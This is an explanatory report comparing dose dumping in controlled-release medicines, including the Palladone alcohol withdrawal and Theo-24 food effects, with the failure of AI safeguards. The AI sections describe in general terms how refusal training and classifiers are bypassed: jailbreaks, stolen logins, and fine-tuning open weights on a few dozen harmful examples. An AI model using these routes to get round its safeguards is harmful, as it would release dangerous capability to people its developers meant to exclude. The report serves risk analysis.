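# Dose dumping in controlled-release medicines and the sudden release of AI capability when safeguards fail

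## What is dose dumping, and what would count as the same failure in an AI system?

Some tablets hold several ordinary doses of a drug and release it slowly so that it works for a whole day. Their safety depends on the part that slows the release. Dose dumping happens when that part fails and all or much of the drug comes out at once. Drug regulators in Europe and the United States expect manufacturers to rule this out before a product reaches patients.

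Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Their most capable models may be able to help with dangerous work, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure, and the developers use safeguards to block that help. If a safeguard fails, users may gain access to all of the dangerous ability, part of it or almost none.

### The once-daily tablet

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a typical case in *Bioavailability Studies Submitted in NDAs or INDs* (2022), its guidance for companies developing new drugs. A company wants to replace a 50-milligram tablet taken three times a day with a single 150-milligram tablet. The daily total stays the same, but three times as much drug is in the stomach after the morning dose. *A review of in vivo and in vitro aspects of alcohol-induced dose dumping* (D'Souza, Mayock and Salt, 2017) notes that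 long-acting products generally contain more drug than ordinary tablets, along with different inactive ingredients that slow its release.

A controlled-release medicine releases its drug over hours instead of at once. Other terms used on labels and in regulations are extended, sustained, prolonged and modified release. The drug load is the total amount of drug in one unit. The release mechanism controls how fast the drug comes out. It can be a matrix that the drug seeps out of, a coating around the drug, or an osmotic pump, in which water entering the tablet pushes the drug out through a small hole. Each unit holds a larger load than an immediate-release one and releases it slowly, so patients have fewer doses to remember and steadier levels of drug in the blood, which can mean milder side effects.

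The peak level, or Cmax, is the highest concentration a drug reaches in the blood. Total exposure, or AUC, is the area under the curve of that concentration over time. The FDA uses the peak as a sign of how fast the body absorbs a drug, and total exposure as a sign of how much it absorbs. Dose dumping mainly raises the peak. Roughly the same 150 milligrams enters the body whether that takes one hour or twenty, so total exposure may hardly change while the peak rises steeply.

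Whether a high peak does harm depends on the drug's therapeutic index, the gap between a dose that helps and a dose that harms. The FDA's *FY2015 Regulatory Science Research Report* explains that for drugs with a narrow index, small differences in dose or blood concentration can make treatment fail or cause life-threatening reactions. Under US regulations, reproduced in the review *Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs*, an index is narrow if the lowest toxic concentration is less than twice the lowest effective concentration, or if the median lethal dose is less than twice the median effective dose.

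Simple arithmetic connects these quantities. Suppose that the peak rises in proportion to the amount of drug released at once. Then

peak after the failure ≈ *f* × *n* × peak after one ordinary dose

where *n* is the number of ordinary doses in the tablet and *f* is the released fraction, the share of the drug that one failure sets free. In the FDA's example *n* is 3. If the whole load comes out, *f* is 1 and the peak triples. For a drug with a narrow index, a tripled peak passes the toxic level even if an ordinary dose was only just strong enough to work. If a third of the load comes out, the patient gets no more at once than an ordinary tablet would have given. (The estimate ignores drug left over from the day before and the slow release of the remainder, and both push the true level somewhat higher.) A designer can therefore lower the danger in two ways, by putting less drug in each unit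 or by making sure that a failure frees only part of it.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the pharmacokinetic and clinical evaluation of modified release dosage forms* (2014) gives the standard definition of dose dumping, which is the unintended, rapid release of "the entire amount or a significant fraction" of the drug in a product. The definition isn't limited to any particular cause. Alcohol is the best-known trigger because the opioid painkiller Palladone left the US market in 2005 over its interaction with alcohol, but a meal can also speed up release from some products. Dose dumping can cause an overdose, but it can also make a drug less effective, because a drug released too early may wear off by the evening, or stomach acid may destroy it before the body can absorb it.

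The agency distinguishes dose dumping from a similar peak caused by slow stomach emptying. A tablet may stay in the stomach for hours, releasing its drug at the designed rate, and the body then absorbs the accumulated drug quickly once the stomach empties. The blood test shows a high peak even though the release mechanism worked correctly. The agency addresses this with advice about meals. For true dose dumping, it wants the company to reformulate the product, and where alcohol is the trigger, it does not generally accept a warning against drinking as the only measure. US regulations are just as strict on paper, requiring a company that claims extended release to show a profile that rules out "any dose dumping".

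### How developers hold back what a model can do

The AI models behind chatbots and software agents consist of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A model's abilities depend on these numbers, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights.

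The same training often gives a model both useful and dangerous abilities. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, gives the example of data on biological sequences and pathogens. This data enables a model to assist with vaccine development, but the same knowledge could help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Developers who want to keep the useful ability commonly leave the underlying knowledge in the model and restrict its use.

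The first and longest stage of training gives a model broad abilities but no reliable habit of declining harmful requests. Developers then use refusal training, in which they train the model further on examples of requests it should turn down, or reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. They also add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those that score as dangerous. Some classifiers check an answer while the model is still producing it and can cut it off partway.

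Access controls limit who may use a model, or who may use it with fewer safeguards. For instance, a developer might give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely. The Frontier Model Forum recognises the risk that outsiders can reach the less protected version through these users, so the developer may require them to follow good security practice.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that the safeguards are still in place when the user breaches them, which matters for the comparison with medicines. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrower one may work for only a single question.

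Because each of these measures can fail, developers combine them. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one fails.

Most of these layers leave the model's underlying ability intact. According to the Frontier Model Forum, refusal training changes a model's surface behaviour without altering what it can do. The best evidence is that researchers have undone this training by fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further, sometimes on just a few dozen harmful examples. A few dozen examples could hardly teach a model chemistry from nothing. They more likely restored access to knowledge it already had. Classifiers and access controls work outside the model and do not change its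 weights.

The exception is capability removal, in which a developer keeps the model from learning the dangerous ability, for example by filtering the training data, or tries to erase the ability afterwards. In mid-2025 the Forum judged these methods less dependable than safeguards applied after deployment, partly because users can put the missing knowledge back.

Anyone who holds an open-weight model also controls most of its safeguards. As *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) pointed out, a small team with access to the weights can remove safeguards cheaply. The sustainable-development institute IISD, summarising the 2026 International AI Safety Report, said that misuse is hardest to prevent and trace with open-weight models. These models are only a few months behind closed systems in capability, according to *Beyond the binary* by the Centre for Future Generations.

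### The comparison, term by term

The comparison between these two fields is only an analogy. It suggests well-defined quantities to look for in AI systems, but their values have to come from tests on those systems, because the chemistry of a tablet is not evidence about software.

| In a controlled-release medicine | In an AI system |
|---|---|
| Drug load: the drug in one unit | The capability in the weights, including abilities the developer withholds |
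| Release mechanism: matrix, coating or osmotic pump | Safeguards and access controls |
| Trigger: alcohol, for some products food, or crushing the tablet | A jailbreak, a stolen login, or fine-tuning of downloaded weights |
| Released fraction: the share of the held-back drug that one failure frees | The share of the withheld capability that one failure makes available |
| Therapeutic index: the gap between a helpful and a harmful dose | The gap between harmless help and help that makes a grave harm possible; no agreed measure exists |
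| Stopping it: nobody can call back a dissolved dose, though doctors can treat the patient | The developer can close an account or repair a safeguard on its own servers, but has no such control over downloaded weights |

The drug load is the easiest of these to know for a medicine, because the manufacturer prints it on the box, but for a model it has to be estimated by experiment. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should test a model both with and without safeguards and publish both results. The test without safeguards estimates the harm that someone with unrestricted access could do, so it is the closest thing to a measurement of the load. Comparing the two results indicates how much the safeguards reduce that harm. The estimate of the load can be too low, because testers cannot be sure they have found everything the model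 can do.

The triggers differ in what they do to the barrier. Alcohol disrupts a tablet's release mechanism, and a ruined matrix does not recover. Fine-tuning downloaded weights is the closest match because it permanently removes the safeguard from that copy. A jailbreak leaves the safeguard in place, so the next user who asks plainly will be refused. With a stolen login, the access control works as designed and admits an authorized account, but the wrong person is using it. All three AI failures can give withheld help to the wrong people, but they require very different repairs from the developer.

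A controlled-release tablet is also supposed to release its full dose by the end of the day, with the mechanism only setting the pace, while a safeguard against weapons help is supposed to hold for as long as the model is in use. Staged deployment is a closer parallel to slow release. In it, a developer opens a new model first to a small group under strict monitoring, then to verified customers and researchers, and later to the public.

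When an AI system runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop a release by interrupting the answer, closing the account or training the model against the new jailbreak, but it cannot take back what the attacker has already read. A partial answer may be of little use or may contain the one step the attacker was missing, so it matters a great deal when the release is detected.

An AI failure is the counterpart of dose dumping if a model had a dangerous ability, a safeguard or access control was withholding it, and one failure then made all or much of it available to someone the developer meant to exclude. A harmful answer to a kind of question that no safeguard covered does not count, because no barrier failed, just as a tablet's release mechanism has not failed when the stomach empties slowly. Deliberate release does not count either. The French company Mistral, for example,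 has published some model weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. This resembles selling an ordinary fast-release tablet, which nobody expects to release its drug slowly.

### Three claims inside the analogy

People who find the comparison persuasive are usually accepting three claims together, and any one of them could be wrong while the others hold.

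One assumption behind the comparison is that AI safeguards fail in a single step. They could instead weaken gradually, with an attacker gaining a little more on each attempt and each remaining layer still taking some effort to get past. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, skilled attackers in 2025 tests got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have worked about 7 percent of the time. That rate is low, but repeated attempts can take little effort, and a model that refuses nine times can still comply on the tenth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, allows for both patterns. Reliability may decline gradually, and safeguards can sometimes make up for one another, but losing one critical barrier can open a route to harm that improvements elsewhere cannot close.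 Whether safeguards fail suddenly or gradually therefore probably depends on the system. A record of what attackers could get immediately before and after a breach would be evidence of which happened.

A separate claim is that a failure releases the model's full capability. A success rate can't test this, because it measures how often safeguards fail and not how much capability each failure releases. The finding that refusal training leaves abilities intact makes full release possible, but does not show that it happens. A jailbreak might work on only one topic, or only with prompts so contorted that the answers get worse. A stolen login gives the thief whatever access that account had, which may be extensive for a trusted researcher and very limited for an ordinary customer. Fine-tuned open-weight models are the most likely to have a released fraction near 1, since users can run them without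 a classifier or account check. To settle the matter, testers would have to compare a jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, on the same dangerous tasks.

The remaining claim is that developers could build AI systems in which one failure releases less. Drug regulators prefer this approach. The European Medicines Agency, for example, asks for a new formulation ahead of a new warning. AI developers could do the equivalent by keeping a dangerous ability out of the model, or by limiting what any one account or breach can reach. The Frontier Model Forum describes specialised models, which might be excellent at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for biological weapons, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can do even after other safeguards have failed. It also notes that filtering out all dual-use material would badly weaken a model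 for legitimate science, medicine and security work, and that a developer who relies on specialised models has to build and maintain several of them. A fair test of any such design would therefore measure both the fraction released under the same attack and the useful work the model can no longer do.

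## How can a controlled-release medicine release its whole dose at once?

How much of the drug escapes when a controlled-release medicine fails depends on how the medicine slows its release. Most oral products use a polymer matrix, a coating around small beads, an osmotic pump, or a resin that binds the drug, and some combine two of these. Each relies on a different physical process, so a trigger that disables one may barely affect another.

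### Matrix tablets

A matrix tablet is a compressed mixture of a drug and a material that slows its release, often hypromellose, a polymer made from cellulose. *Imaging of the Effect of Alcohol-Containing Media* (Mawla, Hanley and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when the tablet gets wet. The polymer at the surface takes up water, swells and forms a layer of gel around a core that is still dry. The drug dissolves in the gel and diffuses out through it. Water keeps moving inwards and turns more of the core into gel, while gut movements wear the gel away from the outside.

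Other matrices barely swell. Several of the opioid painkillers tested in *The Effect of Ethanol on the Release of Opioids* (Walden, Nicholls and colleagues, 2007) hold the drug in waxy material such as hydrogenated vegetable oil. Drug near the surface dissolves first, leaving pores through which the deeper drug has to travel out.

In 1961 Takeru Higuchi, a pharmaceutical chemist, worked out how quickly a drug leaves an ointment that contains it as suspended particles. Drug designers now apply the same equation to matrix tablets:

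Q = √(D(2A − Cs)Cs·t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of a solvent that gets into the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Amount of drug released per unit of surface area by time t | Rises |
| D | Diffusion coefficient: how easily dissolved drug moves through the matrix | Rises if the material softens or dissolves |
| A | Total amount of drug per unit volume of matrix at the start | None, because the manufacturer fixed it |
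| Cs | Solubility of the drug in the matrix | Rises if the drug dissolves better in the new solvent than in water |
| t | Time since release began | None |

Q grows with the square root of t, so release slows over time. This happens because the drug closest to the surface leaves first and the rest has further to travel.

*Customizable 3D Printed Implants Containing Triamcinolone Acetonide* gives a version of the equation for porous matrices. It multiplies D by ε/τ and replaces the Cs inside the brackets with εCs, where ε is the porosity (the share of the matrix that is open pores) and τ is the tortuosity (how winding those pores are). If a solvent dissolves one of the solid ingredients, it leaves new holes, so ε rises and τ usually falls.

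A matrix normally holds far more drug than can dissolve in it at one time, so A is much larger than Cs and the equation is approximately Q = √(2·D·(ε/τ)·A·Cs·t). If a solvent makes the drug four times as soluble, twice as much comes out in any given time, and the amount that used to come out in twelve hours comes out in three. If the solvent also doubles the porosity and halves the tortuosity, the same amount comes out in 45 minutes.

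According to *Chitosan Nanoparticle-Based System*, the Higuchi equation holds only if the drug diffuses in one direction with a constant D, the matrix hardly swells or dissolves, and the surrounding fluid carries the drug away as fast as it emerges. *Mathematical Models as Tools to Predict the Release Kinetic of Fluorescein* recommends using it only for the first 60 percent of release. A hypromellose tablet swells, so it meets these conditions only roughly, and a matrix that falls apart does not meet them. The equation therefore describes a matrix that has become leaky, but in the worst cases of dose dumping the matrix disintegrates, and release can be faster than the equation predicts.

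### Coated beads

A capsule may contain hundreds of tiny beads, each with its own supply of drug and its own coating. In one common design, the coating is a film of ethylcellulose, which does not dissolve in water. Water passes through the film and dissolves the drug, which then diffuses out. The thickness of the film and the number of pores in it determine how fast the drug is released.

Other coatings stay intact in acid and dissolve in less acidic parts of the gut. *Understanding the delivery technology used in ADHD stimulant medications* (Cutler and Hanaie, 2025) describes an amphetamine capsule with two kinds of bead. One releases its drug in the stomach and the other in the small intestine, at a pH of about 5.5. A later product adds a third kind of bead that opens further down the intestine, at about pH 7. Diet and other medicines can change the acidity of the gut and make these coatings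 dissolve at the wrong time.

A coated bead fails when its film dissolves, cracks or becomes too porous. One cracked bead in a capsule of several hundred makes almost no difference to the patient. But anything that affects the film chemically reaches all the beads at about the same time. Dividing the dose among many beads gives little protection against this kind of common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several barriers or compartments together.

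### Osmotic pumps

The simplest osmotic pump is a tablet inside a rigid membrane, usually cellulose acetate, with a small hole drilled by laser. The membrane lets water through but keeps dissolved substances in. The drug, or an added salt or sugar, draws water in by osmosis. The membrane can't stretch, so the pressure rises and pushes drug solution out of the hole. Push-pull pumps, which can also deliver drugs that dissolve poorly, have an extra layer at the bottom that swells and drives the drug out like a piston.

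Keraliya, Patel and colleagues (2012), in *Osmotic Drug Delivery System as a Part of Modified Release Dosage Form*, give the rate of release, which in slightly different symbols is

rate = (S·θ·Δπ / l) × C

where S is the area of the membrane, θ its permeability to water, l its thickness, Δπ the difference in osmotic pressure across it, and C the concentration of drug in the fluid being pumped. While undissolved drug and salt remain inside, C and Δπ stay constant and so does the rate. That makes the pump steadier than a matrix. Food, acidity and stirring also affect it less, since none of them appears in the equation.

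Controlled release from an osmotic pump depends on the membrane staying intact. *Topical Inserts*, a review of products for HIV prevention, lists a potentially higher risk of dose dumping, should the coating rupture, as a drawback of osmotic designs. *Osmotic Pump Drug Delivery Systems* (Almoshari, 2022) also mentions dose dumping and film defects. One type of pump is designed to burst. It has a tiny hole or none at all, so pressure builds until the wall breaks and the contents come out in a single pulse.

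The size of the hole also matters. Pressure can deform the tablet and make delivery unpredictable if the hole is too small, while drug diffuses out without being pumped if it is too large. Keraliya and colleagues give the best diameter as 0.075 to 0.274 millimetres and report that control is lost at 0.368 millimetres and above, but Almoshari recommends 0.6 to 1 millimetre. The right size probably varies with the drug and the type of pump, so neither set of figures is a general safety limit.

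Unlike a capsule of beads, an osmotic tablet usually keeps all of its slow-release drug behind one membrane, so a single defect can affect the whole amount. The ADHD tablet Concerta, for example, has 78 percent of its methylphenidate behind the membrane and the other 22 percent in an outer layer that dissolves immediately.

### Drug bound to a resin

An ion-exchange resin is an insoluble polymer with electrically charged groups fixed to it. A drug with the opposite charge sticks to these groups. Li, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Study on the Complexation and Release Mechanism of Methylphenidate Hydrochloride*, write the release of a positively charged drug as

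Resin⁻–Drug⁺ + A⁺ → Resin⁻–A⁺ + Drug⁺

where A⁺ now stands for a positive ion in the gut, such as sodium or potassium. The ion takes the drug's place on the resin and the drug goes into solution. The exchange itself is quick. In experiments reported in *Development of sustained release fast-melting tablets using ion-exchange resin complexes*, the slow step was the drug's journey through the resin particle or, in coated particles, through the coating.

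These products also tend to fail at the coating. The patent *Modified release formulations containing drug-ion exchange resin complexes* describes earlier work in which resin particles swelled in water, cracked their coating and released the drug too soon. Manufacturing can also crack the coating, as happened with some ethylcellulose-coated particles when they were pressed into the fast-melting tablets. The drug stays attached to the resin until ions reach it, so a cracked coating should release it less abruptly than a burst pump would. But the gut contains plenty of ions, so an uncoated particle may still release its drug much too quickly.

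### Alcohol

Alcohol can affect both the drug and the ingredients that slow its release. D'Souza and colleagues note that opioids dissolve better in solutions containing alcohol, and that some inactive ingredients in controlled-release products dissolve rapidly in it. In the Higuchi equation, this means that the drug's solubility (Cs) and its diffusion coefficient (D) both rise. According to Walden and colleagues, the withdrawn hydromorphone capsule Palladone contained large amounts of release-controlling ingredients that dissolve in 40 percent alcohol but not in water.

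Walden and colleagues, most of whom worked for the drug developer Mundipharma, found no clear correlation between whether a product's ingredients dissolve in alcohol and whether alcohol causes dose dumping. They drew on their own results and unpublished company data. Because the drug, the inactive ingredients and the structure of the tablet interact, they recommended testing every finished product in the laboratory.

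They also tested a different hydromorphone capsule, a twelve-hour product with coated beads, in fluids containing increasing amounts of alcohol. Alcohol at 5 to 15 percent slowed the initial release. At 30 percent the initial release was at normal speed, and at 35 to 40 percent it was faster for about the first hour, after which the beads released drug at the usual rate. The coating had let some drug out early without failing altogether, and the team estimated that a patient's peak level would rise by 15 to 30 percent. Mawla and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, note that hypromellose matrices have also held up well in laboratory tests.

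After a strong drink, the alcohol concentration in the stomach falls quickly. Fluid already in the stomach and new secretions dilute the alcohol, which also moves into the intestine, where the body absorbs it quickly. In one study that Walden and colleagues cite, half of a 40 percent alcohol solution had left the stomach after about 28 minutes. The release mechanism therefore has to withstand concentrated alcohol for a short time, and a coating that needs several hours to dissolve in it may not dissolve completely.

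### A fatty breakfast

The asthma drug theophylline showed in the 1980s that an ordinary meal could do the same. It is effective at blood levels of roughly 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre. Above 20, it can cause persistent vomiting, disturbed heart rhythms and seizures that can kill, according to the label of the once-daily capsule Theo-24, reproduced by the drug database DrugCentral.

The FDA had approved three theophylline products for once-daily use, amid some controversy. Hendeles, Weinberger and colleagues had specific concerns about the data behind the first, Theo-24 (*Food-Induced “Dose-Dumping” from a Once-a-Day Theophylline Product*, 1985). They gave eight healthy volunteers single doses of Theo-24, once after an overnight fast and once after a breakfast of bacon and eggs, and compared both with a theophylline solution.

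The volunteers absorbed the drug very slowly without food, and only 71 percent of it reached the blood. When they took it with breakfast, they absorbed all of it within 24 hours, about half in a single four-hour period, and the average peak blood level was 2.3 times as high. Four of the eight had toxic effects after the meal, but none did when fasting. Hendeles and colleagues estimated that, with repeated doses, a dose that gave a safe peak of 15 micrograms per millilitre on an empty stomach would push six of the eight into the potentially toxic range if taken with food.

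Eight people is a small sample, but each of them took the drug both ways, so differences between people can't explain the result. Faster release explains only part of the higher peak. Going from 71 to 100 percent absorbed would by itself raise blood levels by a factor of about 1.4, leaving a factor of about 1.6 for the faster release. The rapid absorption also began unexpectedly late, generally six to eight hours after the dose, so a patient who felt well at mid-morning could still have been in danger that afternoon.

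Theo-24 capsules contain hundreds of coated beads, each of which the label describes as a separate extended-release system. The meal evidently affected enough beads at once to produce a steep rise, much as one would expect from a common-cause failure.

The product caused the problem, not theophylline itself. Food makes no clinically important difference to ordinary fast-release theophylline. *Food induced changes in theophylline absorption from a once‐a‐day theophylline product* (Steffensen and Pedersen, 1986) reports that eight adults absorbed another once-daily brand, Uniphyllin, very similarly with and without breakfast. According to label information reproduced by DrugCentral, a high-fat meal raised the peak drug level from another extended-release tablet but caused no precipitous rise.

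A meal could disturb a release mechanism in several ways. It makes the stomach less acidic, brings in bile, which acts like a detergent, and keeps large tablets in the stomach longer. Tablet size may also matter. *Development of a Once-Daily Modified-Release Formulation for the Short Half-Life RIPK1 Inhibitor* reports that a high-fat meal affected a 480-milligram tablet of an experimental drug more than a 240-milligram one, although the larger tablet still worked as a once-daily product. The researchers had suspected before the tests that larger tablets might stay in the stomach longer.

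The Theo-24 label now includes a warning about taking the capsule less than an hour before a high-fat meal, especially at doses of 900 milligrams or more. Manufacturers still test for food-induced dose dumping. *Bioequivalence, Food-Effect Assessment and Exploratory IVIVC*, for instance, compares fed and fasting blood levels for two versions of the prostate drug tamsulosin, partly to judge this risk.

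### Crushing and chewing

People who have trouble swallowing sometimes crush their tablets. The patent application *Dosage forms using drug-loaded ion exchange resins* (2005) says crushing most extended-release products is potentially dangerous because it changes how they release the drug.

In a matrix tablet, the time a drug needs to diffuse out of a particle grows with the square of the particle's width. If someone grinds a tablet 10 millimetres across into grains of half a millimetre, the width falls by a factor of 20 and the release time by a factor of 400, so twelve hours becomes less than two minutes. The matrix material is the same, but the drug has a shorter distance to travel. Damage to an osmotic pump acts more directly, because breaking the membrane removes the mechanism that controls release.

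Small coated particles can survive rougher handling if it doesn't break them. Patients may open some bead capsules and sprinkle the contents on apple sauce, as long as they don't chew the beads. *Methods and Characteristics of Drug Extraction from Ion-Exchange-Resin-Mediated Preparations*, however, describes chewable methylphenidate tablets that keep their extended release when chewed, because the drug stays bound to the resin inside each particle.

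### Heat on a skin patch

A patch holds a supply of drug against the skin, often enough for several days, and the drug diffuses through the skin into the blood. Heat speeds up diffusion in both the patch and the skin and increases blood flow under the skin, which carries the drug away faster, so labels for patches containing fentanyl, a very strong opioid, warn against heating pads, electric blankets and hot baths. Damaged skin can have a similar effect. Cutler and Hanaie report that people absorb more of a stimulant, and faster, from a patch on inflamed skin.

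A patch rarely releases its whole dose at once, and someone can peel it off to stop the supply. However, this does not end exposure immediately. After patients remove a methylphenidate patch, the drug already in their skin probably continues to enter the blood for a while.

### The early burst of an injected depot

Some injected medicines last for weeks because they form a depot, a small store of drug in a material that breaks down slowly in the body. Many depots release a noticeable amount of drug in the first hours or days, which drug designers call the burst. This drug comes mostly from material at or near the depot's surface.

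The burst resembles dose dumping because it can push the blood level above the intended range. If a one-month depot releases 10 percent of its drug on the first day, the patient gets three days' supply in one day, which could matter for a potent drug. But the other 90 percent still comes out on schedule, and the manufacturer can measure the burst in advance and allow for it when choosing the dose. The extra drug is sometimes useful because it brings the patient up to an effective level sooner. In dose dumping, by contrast, the release mechanism has failed. A large enough unintended burst would also meet the regulators' definition of dose dumping, so the difference is partly one of degree.

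### Why speed raises the peak

A calculation shows how much the speed of release matters. A hypothetical tablet contains 24 milligrams of a drug and releases it evenly over 24 hours. The body absorbs each milligram immediately and removes half of the amount present every three hours.

Let T be the release time, 24 hours, and let k be the elimination rate constant, which describes how quickly the body clears the drug. With a half-life of three hours, k = ln 2 / 3, or about 0.231 per hour, and kT is about 5.55. When the tablet works, drug builds up in the body until the amount cleared each hour almost equals the 1 milligram arriving. The highest amount present is

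dose × (1 − e^(−kT)) / kT ≈ 4.3 milligrams

If the tablet releases everything at once, all 24 milligrams are in the body together. Dividing the second amount by the first gives

kT / (1 − e^(−kT)) ≈ 5.6

so the peak is 5.6 times as high. Total exposure is the same in both cases. It equals the dose divided by k and by the volume of fluid through which the drug spreads, and release time does not enter into it. Slow release protects the patient because the body clears most of the early drug before the later drug arrives.

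The multiple depends heavily on the half-life:

| Half-life of the drug | Peak after complete, immediate release, compared with even release over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16.6 times |
| 3 hours | 5.6 times |
| 6 hours | 3.0 times |
| 12 hours | 1.8 times |

Almoshari considers drugs with half-lives of one to six hours the most suitable for osmotic pumps, because the body clears them too quickly for an ordinary tablet's effect to last. The drugs that benefit most from controlled release are therefore also the ones whose peak blood level rises most when the release mechanism fails.

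This simplified model treats the body as a single container and covers one dose, with nothing left over from the day before. It also assumes instant absorption, which exaggerates the peak. If absorption has a half-life of one hour, the multiple in the main example falls from 5.6 to about 3.2. For some drugs, dose dumping is worse than the model predicts. The body clears theophylline less efficiently at high concentrations, for example, so a fast release can increase total exposure as well as the peak.

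The formula gives about the right multiple for theophylline. The drug's half-life in healthy non-smoking adults averages 8.7 hours, for which the formula gives 2.2, and Hendeles and colleagues measured 2.3. The close match is partly luck, because their volunteers took hours to absorb the drug and absorbed more of it with food.

The danger grows with the amount of drug in the tablet as well as the speed of release, but the peak in normal use barely reflects that amount. Suppose the manufacturer of the 24-milligram tablet had instead made a 12-milligram tablet lasting 12 hours. Both release 1 milligram an hour, and their normal peaks are almost identical, at 4.1 milligrams in the body for the smaller tablet and 4.3 for the larger. If they fail completely, the smaller tablet puts 12 milligrams into the body and the larger puts in 24. A two-day version with 48 milligrams would still normally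 peak at about 4.3 milligrams, but a complete failure would raise that peak elevenfold.

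## What did the Palladone withdrawal and later alcohol studies show?

In July 2005, Purdue Pharma agreed to the FDA's request to withdraw Palladone, its once-daily capsule of the opioid hydromorphone, from the US market after about six months of sales. A company trial had shown that drinking spirits with the capsule raised the drug's peak level more than fivefold on average. Other manufacturers later ran similar tests on their own opioid products, and alcohol did not cause dose dumping in several of them.

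Palladone capsules came in four strengths, from 12 to 32 milligrams. The official label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Palladone, describes a study in which a 12-milligram capsule gave the same total exposure as four ordinary 3-milligram doses taken six hours apart. A patient whose capsule released everything at once would in effect take all four doses together, or more than ten with the largest capsule.

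### Signs before the trial

When the FDA approved Palladone in 2004, it was worried about abuse. Bob Rappaport, who headed the FDA's painkiller division, recalled in *Summary Review for Regulatory Action* (2010) that the plan was to launch the drug in phases and look for abuse before doctors prescribed it widely. The withdrawal came too soon for anyone to find out whether the plan worked.

The abuse tests had already given a sign of the alcohol problem. Robert Meyer, an FDA official, described them to outside advisers at the FDA's *Advisory Committee for Pharmaceutical Science* (2005). He did not name the product, but the details match Palladone. Testers had exposed it to strong alcohol for a long time, as someone trying to extract the drug might, and the drug came out. The FDA's clinical reviewers did not realise that this might also happen inside a patient. Meyer thought this was perhaps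 because the test was so unlike the stomach, where a capsule spends less time and other fluids dilute the alcohol. The standard release tests before approval included no further work on alcohol.

The capsule's alcohol-soluble ingredients also suggested the danger. Ajaz Hussain, another FDA official, told the committee that everyone who looked at the formula had called the result a "no brainer". They said this in hindsight, but at least one publication had warned of the problem before the withdrawal. In March 2005, four months earlier, the drug bulletin The Medical Letter said that alcohol could make the capsule release a lethal dose, as its *In Brief* (2005) later noted.

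Palladone's release mechanism failed badly with alcohol, although it had passed the usual test with another common trigger, food. According to the FDA label, meals had no significant effect on the drug's peak level or total exposure.

### The trial in volunteers

In the laboratory, hydromorphone left the capsule faster as the alcohol concentration rose. Walden and colleagues report that this result prompted the manufacturer to run a trial in people. The company enrolled 48 healthy adults and gave the capsule to 24 on an empty stomach and 24 after a standard meal. All of them first took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, so that a sudden release would not stop their breathing. Each volunteer then took a 12-milligram capsule four times, once with each of four 240-millilitre drinks containing 0, 4, 20 and 40 percent alcohol. This crossover design let the researchers compare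 each person's results with and without alcohol.

Meyer likened the three strengths to beer, a mixed drink and straight whiskey. But all three drinks were the same volume, so the strongest came to about a third of a bottle of spirits, or more than five American shots. The volunteers drank it in about five minutes.

Walden and colleagues give these results for the fasting group, where 1 means no change from water:

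| Alcohol in the drink | Peak level: mean ratio (range) | Total exposure: mean ratio (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.06 (0.73–1.96) | 1.00 (0.48–1.85) |
| 20% | 1.89 (0.76–5.72) | 0.96 (0.41–1.46) |
| 40% | 5.53 (0.77–15.8) | 1.26 (0.61–3.35) |

With the strongest drink, the volunteers' mean peak drug level was 5.5 times as high as with water, but their mean total exposure rose by only 26 percent. Dividing 5.5 by 1.26 leaves a factor of about 4.4, which must come from faster release of the drug.

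Individual results varied widely around the averages. One volunteer's peak was almost 16 times as high with 40 percent alcohol as with water, while at least one other person's peak was 23 percent lower. People's stomachs empty at different speeds and dilute a drink to different degrees, which may explain part of the spread. Ordinary variation from one dose to the next probably explains some of it too, since a person's ratio can be high because the peak with alcohol was unusually high or because the peak with water happened to be unusually low.

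Results with the weakest drink, 4 percent alcohol, give an idea of how large this ordinary variation is. Total exposure was unchanged on average, but individual ratios ranged from about half to nearly double. This makes it hard to interpret the label's statement that the drink almost doubled the peak in certain people. The statement is true of the highest peak ratio in the table, 1.96, but the mean peak rose by only 6 percent and the lowest ratio was 0.73. If each volunteer had taken the capsule with water twice, the researchers could have seen how often a peak doubles without alcohol. The finding for the 40 percent drink doesn't need that comparison, because random variation in 24 people would not raise the mean more than fivefold.

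Food gave some protection, but the strongest drink still raised the mean peak 3.5-fold in the group that had eaten, and the largest individual rise was sixfold. D'Souza and colleagues point out that an empty stomach contains much less fluid to dilute the alcohol.

The company ran a second trial, in healthy men, to find out how close together the drink and the capsule had to be for alcohol to affect the drug. Alcohol taken three hours before the capsule or four hours after it did not change how the drug moved through the body. The danger was therefore limited to a few hours around the dose, but a patient who took the capsule with an evening drink would be exposed to it every day.

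The trial measured drug levels but could not show how ill a patient would have become, because naltrexone blocked the drug's effects. In some ways it understated the danger. The volunteers took the smallest capsule on the market, whereas patients treated for several months in the safety trials averaged 40 to 50 milligrams a day. Alcohol also depresses breathing, which adds to the opioid's effect even if the capsule releases the drug as designed. However, doctors were supposed to prescribe Palladone only to people already used to opioids, who can tolerate more than healthy volunteers. An FDA alert from July 2005, *Palladone Extended Release Capsules*, concluded that the levels in the trial might be lethal even for them.

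### The same drug in an osmotic tablet

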